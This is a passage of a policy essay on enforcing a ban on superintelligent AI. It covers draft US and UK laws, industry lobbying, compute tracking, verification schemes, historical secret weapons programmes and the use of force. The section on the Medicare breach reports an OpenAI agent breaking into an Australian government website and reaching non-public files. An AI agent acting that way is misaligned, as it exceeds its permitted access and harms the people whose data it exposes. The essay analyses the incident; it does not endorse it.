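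The new department could act faster than a court. Companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and it could order them to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. But it would be a cabinet department, so the president could dismiss its head at will. The bill's pause on advanced AI lasts only until the department has rules and a review process, so a secretary friendly to the industry could end the pause early by adopting weak rules. The prohibition on superintelligence would remain law, but the same administration would decide how strictly to enforce it.

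### The penalties for building a bomb

Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum sentence in their AI bill as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but it is five years shorter than the minimum for the main nuclear offence. That offence, in the Atomic Energy Act at 42 U.S.C. 2122, is knowingly taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without the government's authority. Section 2272 sets the punishment at 25 years to life.

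| | AI bill | Atomic Energy Act, weapons offence |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term | Up to 20 years | 25 years to life |
| State of mind | Recklessness is enough | Knowing participation |
| Who can go to prison | Some decision-makers, and people outside companies | Anyone who takes part |
| Distinctive extra penalty | Dissolution of the company | Fine of up to $2 million |

The sponsors may have been thinking of lesser offences. Another federal statute sets a maximum of 20 years for knowingly helping a terrorist group, or a state that sponsors terrorism, with a nuclear weapons programme. Anyone who wilfully runs a reactor without a licence usually faces up to ten years. "Similar" fairly describes this group of penalties as a whole, but not the penalty for making a nuclear weapon. The AI bill is stricter than the weapons offence in one respect, because it punishes people who did not know they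 were building what it bans.

The defendants would also be very different from those under a nuclear weapons ban. No lawful industry profits from getting as close as possible to a private atomic bomb. The contractors who make American warheads work for the government, and nobody lobbies for the right to make their own. AI companies already sell systems that fall just short of what the bill would prohibit, or that it would perhaps prohibit. The threat of prison may stop their executives from breaking the law, but it also gives them a strong reason to lobby to change it.

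### Powers in the British draft

ControlAI's draft is harsher on paper. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, every copy of it and the hardware used to build it, except for anything investigators needed as evidence.

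The fines alone might not stop a very rich company. A company with a turnover of £20 billion a year would owe up to £2 billion at first and then £2.7 million a day, or about £1 billion a year. Investors who expected a superintelligence to earn many times that could treat the fine as a cost of the project. The 2025 Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, which would require developers to submit models for federal testing, might deter such a company even less. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's minimum fine as $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is under 1.5% of revenue for a company that earns $25 billion.

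Personal liability is harder to pass on to shareholders, and the British draft extends it to everyone who takes part. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they didn't intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might, and took all reasonable steps to prevent this. A junior programmer could fail this test, although a judge would have to consider the programmer's rank when sentencing.

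Ministers could act before a trial. If they had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, they could send an inspector into business premises to operate and test the system, without letting the company watch or keep the results. The home secretary could suspend an activity by written notice. In an emergency the home secretary could also order a company that had broken no law to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. Anyone who ignored such an order would risk two years in prison. The draft gives companies no special right of appeal, so they would have to ask the ordinary courts to review the decision.

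### How a company can weaken a ban lawfully

Lobbyists can change whom a law covers. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The final version caps the fines at $3 million and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe superintelligent AI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything, so a revenue test could miss it.

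Companies can also sue. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Californian law that required developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. If a law this mild led to a constitutional case, a company threatened with dissolution would surely bring one too. It could ask the judge to suspend the ban during the case, and a year's delay might give it enough time to build the agent.

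Companies could escape the British draft by moving abroad more easily than they could escape American nuclear law, which can apply to Americans overseas. ControlAI's draft exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. A London laboratory that rented a data centre in Texas would have to move its managers as well, because decisions taken in London might count as a substantial part of the work. Manus, which makes AI agents, made a similar move in 2025, when it transferred its headquarters from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials then began to review the sale, so a company that leaves a country does not always escape its authorities.

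In the United States, companies can ask Congress to override state laws, which is called preemption. The industry usually argues that nobody can comply with 50 different sets of rules. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes a later bill, sent to committee, that proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state laws.

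Trump then took up the cause with a December 2025 order that set up legal attacks on states whose AI laws his administration considers too burdensome, although Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, point out that it suggests leaving child safety to the states. The order cannot cancel a state law. The government still has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. If Congress passed a broad preemption law, that law could void a state's ban on superintelligence however many people had voted for it, much as federal law defeated Oakland's ban on nuclear weapons work. A national ban would be safe from preemption and would answer the complaint about 50 sets of rules.

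### Money in elections

Donors can try to choose the legislators. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation under national rules. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, though none of the three donors wants a ban. These sums are early contributions and commitments, and the committees' final spending may differ.

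The November 2026 elections went badly for the industry's position on state laws. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements against Republican incumbents who had voted in 2025 to block state AI laws, and that Democrats unseated Republicans in swing districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Candidates who campaigned for AI safety also won or were close to winning, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unexpectedly won the governor's race after promising to keep a halt on new data centres until the state passed rules for them. But Democrats did well generally, and the cost of living mattered to many voters, so AI policy may have decided few of these contests.

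Counting winners is also a poor way to measure what political money buys, because donors can give to candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent over $130 million in 2024, including about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of the industry. Brown lost, and a little over eight months later Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Many things contributed to both results. Still, other senators could see that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them, and Leading the Future has openly copied Fairshake's approach.

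Companies can also appeal directly to voters. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made most ride-hailing drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers, which passed in 2020 with 59% of the vote. In 2026 technology executives helped fund the campaign against a proposed California wealth tax on billionaires. Curi reports that the tax was heading for defeat, though Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed it.

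Companies can defeat a ban without persuading anyone to vote against it, by sponsoring a rival measure. Klaus and colleagues explain that if two competing initiatives both pass in California, the one with the larger majority becomes law. If 55% of voters approved a ban on superintelligence and 60% approved a milder licensing scheme sponsored by the companies, the licensing scheme would become law. The companies could also simply oppose the ban, since Californians who are unsure tend to vote no, and only 35% of the initiatives that have reached the ballot there have passed.

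### The Medicare breach

A regulator that depends on companies to report their own violations will often learn of them late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The public learned of it two weeks later. Global News reported that the agent had reached public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable".

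OpenAI took somewhere between ten days and six weeks to report what it had found. A strict deadline could shorten that. California already gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents, although a breach that injured nobody might not qualify. But no deadline would have helped before August, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done. Outsiders with access to the company's logs might have found the breach sooner.

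A ban would discourage honest reporting, since a company that reported an accidental superintelligence might be confessing to a crime. To counter this, ControlAI's draft would require ministers to set up a scheme under which developers who had taken the required precautions could report accidents without fear of prosecution, and people who informed on others before coming under investigation themselves would be treated more leniently.

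American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. The bargain does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. It works partly because pilots share the danger of a crash and have little to gain from hiding a mistake, whereas an AI company that had almost finished a system worth billions would have a great deal to gain from hiding a violation.

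### Witnesses, inspectors and suppliers

Employees are a better source when the company itself has something to hide. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. Money probably explains part of the difference, because a person who reveals that a company has cheated the government can claim part of what the government recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Protection alone had done little for whistleblowers. In 82% of cases where an employee came forward by name, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

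The British draft offers anonymous channels, immunity for people who acted in good faith, and criminal penalties for employers who retaliate, but no reward. That may not be enough to persuade an engineer to report a company if its dissolution would make their shares worthless. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, a £2 billion fine would produce a reward of at least £200 million. A reward that large might tempt an informant to wait for the offence and the fine to grow. A law on superintelligence should therefore offer the largest rewards for early warnings, even if officials stop the project before anyone owes a fine.

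Inspectors who work on site can find problems that nobody reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors permanently at American nuclear power stations for decades, and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. But inspectors were at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio the whole time that acid was eating a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, when less than half an inch of steel was left. The commission had wanted the operator to shut down and look for cracks by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002. An inspector inside an AI company would need the power to stop a training run, and superiors willing to back the decision when each day of delay was costing the company millions.

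A government could enforce a ban through suppliers. A developer that can't buy chips or rent computing power can't train a large model, so the government could make both conditional on compliance. Congress is already considering conditions on sales abroad. A bipartisan Senate bill on exports to high-risk buyers went to committee in April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). At home, ControlAI's draft would require all suppliers of computing power to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

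This rule is weak because the suppliers are often not independent. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a cloud company that reported its customer could destroy its own investment. Google also designs its own AI chips and trains its models in its own data centres. In that case the supplier and the customer are the same company, so the government would have to send its own inspectors.

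## Finding and stopping secret projects

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if they know it exists. A company with customers and shareholders could hardly hide a large one for long, but a government might. No court could order that government to stop, so the ban would depend on whether other countries discovered the project in time and could stop it.

### What outsiders can observe

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking new chips, checking how their owners use them, and finding undeclared chips. They think governments could do the first two with methods that exist or are in prospect, but expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

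New chips are the easiest to follow because few companies can make them, and today nobody could hide a factory able to make the most advanced ones. Production depends on TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors in these companies' plants could count what they ship, and governments could halt production if they lost track.

Chips already on the market are harder to find. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of the most advanced ones and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder probably belongs to smaller firms that officials could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15% of the chips.

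A big data centre stands out because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Ten thousand H100 chips draw roughly 10 megawatts day and night, and usually need a row of cooling towers that looks out of place beside a fairly small building. One program for searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also limited, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

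The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach two limits already discussed, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips at one site | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations (US House bill) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (draft treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A power supply of about 130 megawatts | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers | 29 days | 3 days |
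| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | Very little | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites therefore reliably find sites only down to about the size needed to reach the American limit in a month, and they would probably miss one just big enough to reach the treaty's stricter limit in that time. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret installation of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

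People often reveal more about a secret project than buildings do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help, which suggests that their present methods are inadequate.

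### Checking what known chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent checks on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
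| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | Usable now |
| Network taps | Devices examine the data that chips exchange | Needs development |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place | Needs development |
| Features inside chips | Each chip keeps a record of its own activity | Some security features are common, but using them for verification is unsolved |

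If a data centre had sensors, its owner would first declare what the centre had run. Inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on computers they trusted, to see whether it gave the declared results. They would then compare the amount of computing the declared work required with the total estimated from the sensor readings. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of the total, the owner would have to explain the other 20%.

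Baker and colleagues think any of the six methods could eventually verify compliance by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work. The three that depend on people are available sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work if the staff were loyal.

A 2025 report by Ben Harack and co-authors at Oxford addresses similar questions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the report's proposal combines on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras with cryptographic evidence of how a developer trained a model. It also includes challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where inspectors suspect a violation.

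Aarne and Petrie want hardware to do more of this work. They would attach a guarantee processor to each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from doing something forbidden. Their scheme has four main steps:

1. Rival states agree on a design. If they can't, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only when the two processors agreed.
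2. Inspectors watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they test one in a thousand and somebody has tampered with 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one bad device.
3. An international body registers each device and checks at random that it is still where it should be.
4. Officials register older chips that lack the processor, and recall some of them to have it fitted.

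Nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would trust. Some commercial chips have similar security features, but their designers had less powerful attackers in mind.

Other estimates, for the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, are more optimistic about time and cost. In that scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by confining advanced AI to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, says that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the initial hardware at several billion dollars, with a further 0.1–1% on the cost of each new data centre. That is very little compared with what companies spend on AI. But this equipment would not reveal undeclared chips.

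### Five chances in three

Suppose enforcers have five independent ways to find a secret project: satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, staff movements and foreign intelligence. Each has a 30% chance of finding it in a given year. The project escapes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance of catching it within a year is 83%. The chance of catching it within two years is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

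But the channels are unlikely to be independent. A government that can falsify sales records may also control the power company and the press. Two cases in the table include some chance that all five channels share a blind spot and can never find the project. In the last row, all five channels provide the same piece of information.

| Relationship between the channels | Caught within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
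|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% chance of a common blind spot | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| 50% chance of a common blind spot | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| All five repeat one signal | 30% | 51% | 83% |

If the five detection channels share a blind spot, waiting longer soon stops improving the chance of finding a secret project. Adding a sixth channel that fails for different reasons would help more than improving the existing five.

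*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method that looks for signs of training in five-minute stretches of a single building's power data. If each test had a 1% false-alarm rate, continuous testing would wrongly flag an innocent data centre about three times a day. The method therefore combines evidence from many tests in a way that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm low, however long the monitoring lasts. It works against most attempts at concealment, and many of the others slow the training down or make it less effective. But in some cases the evidence doesn't accumulate, so monitoring for longer would not help.

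Whether these detection rates are high enough depends on how long a secret project would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks officials could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in huge data centres and the makers keep customer records. It estimates that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project's researchers had differing intuitions about this and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

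At today's count, 1.5% is still about 300,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, they could take a little over three months to perform 10²⁷ operations, the loosest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The estimate of a decade therefore holds only if an intelligence explosion needs far more computing than one very large training run. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a much faster case, in which automated research produces extremely powerful systems within months. In that case, even five independent channels would have only a 59% chance of finding the project in the first six months.

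### Secret weapons programmes

Governments have kept weapons programmes secret for much longer than two years. The starting dates below are approximate, because most programmes grew out of earlier research.

| Programme | Began | Came to light | Years | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
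| South Africa, nuclear explosives | 1974 | 1977 | 3 | Satellite images of a test site |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Intelligence about its suppliers |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Laboratory analysis of samples |

Iraq began its enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) kept visiting declared buildings at a research centre where Iraqi scientists were doing secret work in others. After the Gulf War of 1991, a defector's information and much more intrusive inspections exposed the programme. Until then the agency had mainly checked that declared material was still in place. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the agency's target as a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, but that is little help when the work is in a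 building inspectors don't monitor. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which applies only to countries that accept it. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice and test for traces of undeclared work.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons research, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials had strong suspicions but little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped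 within a few years. Countries also spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it prepared a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, so it was not violating the treaty. A Soviet satellite photographed the site in 1977, and foreign pressure stopped the test. The country still went on to build six bombs. It later dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991, and admitted in March 1993 that they had existed. The government then let inspectors visit any site they wanted, and the inspectors used old production records to check that no bomb material was missing.

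Libya bought enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British agencies learned of the trade, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to outlaw private trafficking in such weapons and to control exports of related equipment.

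Inspectors caught North Korea's deception about its plutonium early, but they couldn't stop its weapons programme. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but samples showed that it had probably done so several times. In February 1993, the agency used American satellite images to support a demand for access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that withdrawal, left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

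The five programmes ran for a total of 40 years before they were discovered. That is one discovery for every eight years of operation, or 12.5% a year, far below the 83% in the example. At that rate, enforcers would have a 74% chance of finding an AI project that needed ten years, but only about a 6% chance of finding one that needed six months. The 12.5% may be too high, because the sample leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered. It may also be too low, because satellites are better now and an AI project would depend on a few suppliers. I would rely on it only as a rough estimate.

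### What makes hiding easier

More efficient training is the biggest threat to detection, because a project that needs fewer chips also needs less power and fewer people. Aarne and Petrie answer that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use better AI to defend against everyone else. That is reasonable if the leading developers are allowed to keep advancing, but a ban would forbid it. Enforcers would then have to defend a fixed limit while the computing power needed to reach it fell.

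Smuggling adds to the stock of chips that nobody can trace. Aarne and Petrie observe that after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways around them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the central estimate for 2024. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a secret project would still have to gain control of enough of them.

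Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, which could make each site less conspicuous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on thousands of home computers. Spreading the work over a handful of data centres is much more plausible, which is a good reason to track chips as well as buildings.

### Sabotage and air strikes

If enforcers find a secret project, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and let countries escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. They admit that their draft treaty leaves little time for this, because it lets countries keep their existing chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild.

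The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on threats of sabotage instead of a treaty. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control. The rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

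Data centres seem vulnerable to attack. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that fairly cheap attacks could disable leading American sites for months. But critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that they might miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms, or mistake harmless work for one. Researchers at RAND warned that an attack might fail to stop the project and still start a war. The threat of attack also works best against sites that rivals can see, so it gives a government a reason to hide its most important work.

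Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The bombing badly damaged the main enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, and for months afterwards they could not account for the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, so they evidently did not think the first campaign had solved the problem.

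The strikes show that force can destroy known facilities and delay a programme, but that it can also deprive the enforcers of their best source of information. A secret AI project might recover faster than Iran's enrichment plants if its staff had kept a copy of the model and could find other chips. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it would be far riskier for the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres.

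Force also raises a question of legitimacy. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it attacked another country to prevent something it does not forbid itself. A state that bombed a foreign laboratory while running a similar project at home would have an even weaker claim to be enforcing a common rule.

Enforcers can also raise false alarms. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction, and found no active programme. Suppose that enforcers watch 50 countries, one of which is cheating. Each year they have an 83% chance of detecting the cheat and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each innocent country. They should expect about 2.5 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones a year, so about three-quarters of their suspicions would be mistaken. That error rate is tolerable for ordering inspections but not for ordering air strikes.

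### The cost to privacy

Most of the surveillance would at first fall on companies, and counting chips in a warehouse does not reveal what anyone writes to a chatbot. Baker and colleagues propose limiting surveillance to very large projects, using methods that keep models and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also explores ways to check developers' claims without exposing their secrets.

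Researchers would be the most exposed. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check that scientists were not working on forbidden subjects. They answer the charge of authoritarianism by noting that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they argue that international controls and narrow powers could limit abuse. This reply has some merit, but a government could easily use a list of what every AI scientist is working on against its critics.

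If the computing needed for a dangerous system kept falling to a third each year, surveillance would have to spread much further. To keep the same protection, enforcers would have to lower the draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips to a single chip after about two and a half years, and later monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their restrictions on research are meant to keep that need from arising. If those restrictions failed, the public would have to give up either the ban or much of its privacy, and voters who had supported the ban might reasonably change their minds.

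### If a ban only delays

No enforcement system is likely to last for ever. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI 2040 plan itself puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. If the risk is constant, it is a little over 6% a year, and the agreement has an even chance of lasting about ten and a half years. The history of arms control gives similar reason for caution. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

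Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, though it might not be enough. By the earlier calculation, ten years of delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points (for example, from 10% to 2.5%) if AI would have ended all deaths, but by only 0.75 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. Researchers could hardly achieve either reduction if the ban also stopped safety research.

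The delay also has to result in a safer builder. Rodriguez and Cox report that under the AI Futures Project's plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, because the open ones would keep advancing. Under a complete ban, there would be no open projects to stay ahead of it. A secret laboratory might then build the first superintelligence with fewer outside critics and less safety research than today's companies have. The best protection is to ban building strictly, allow safety research, and start inspections before any government has had years to hide its chips.
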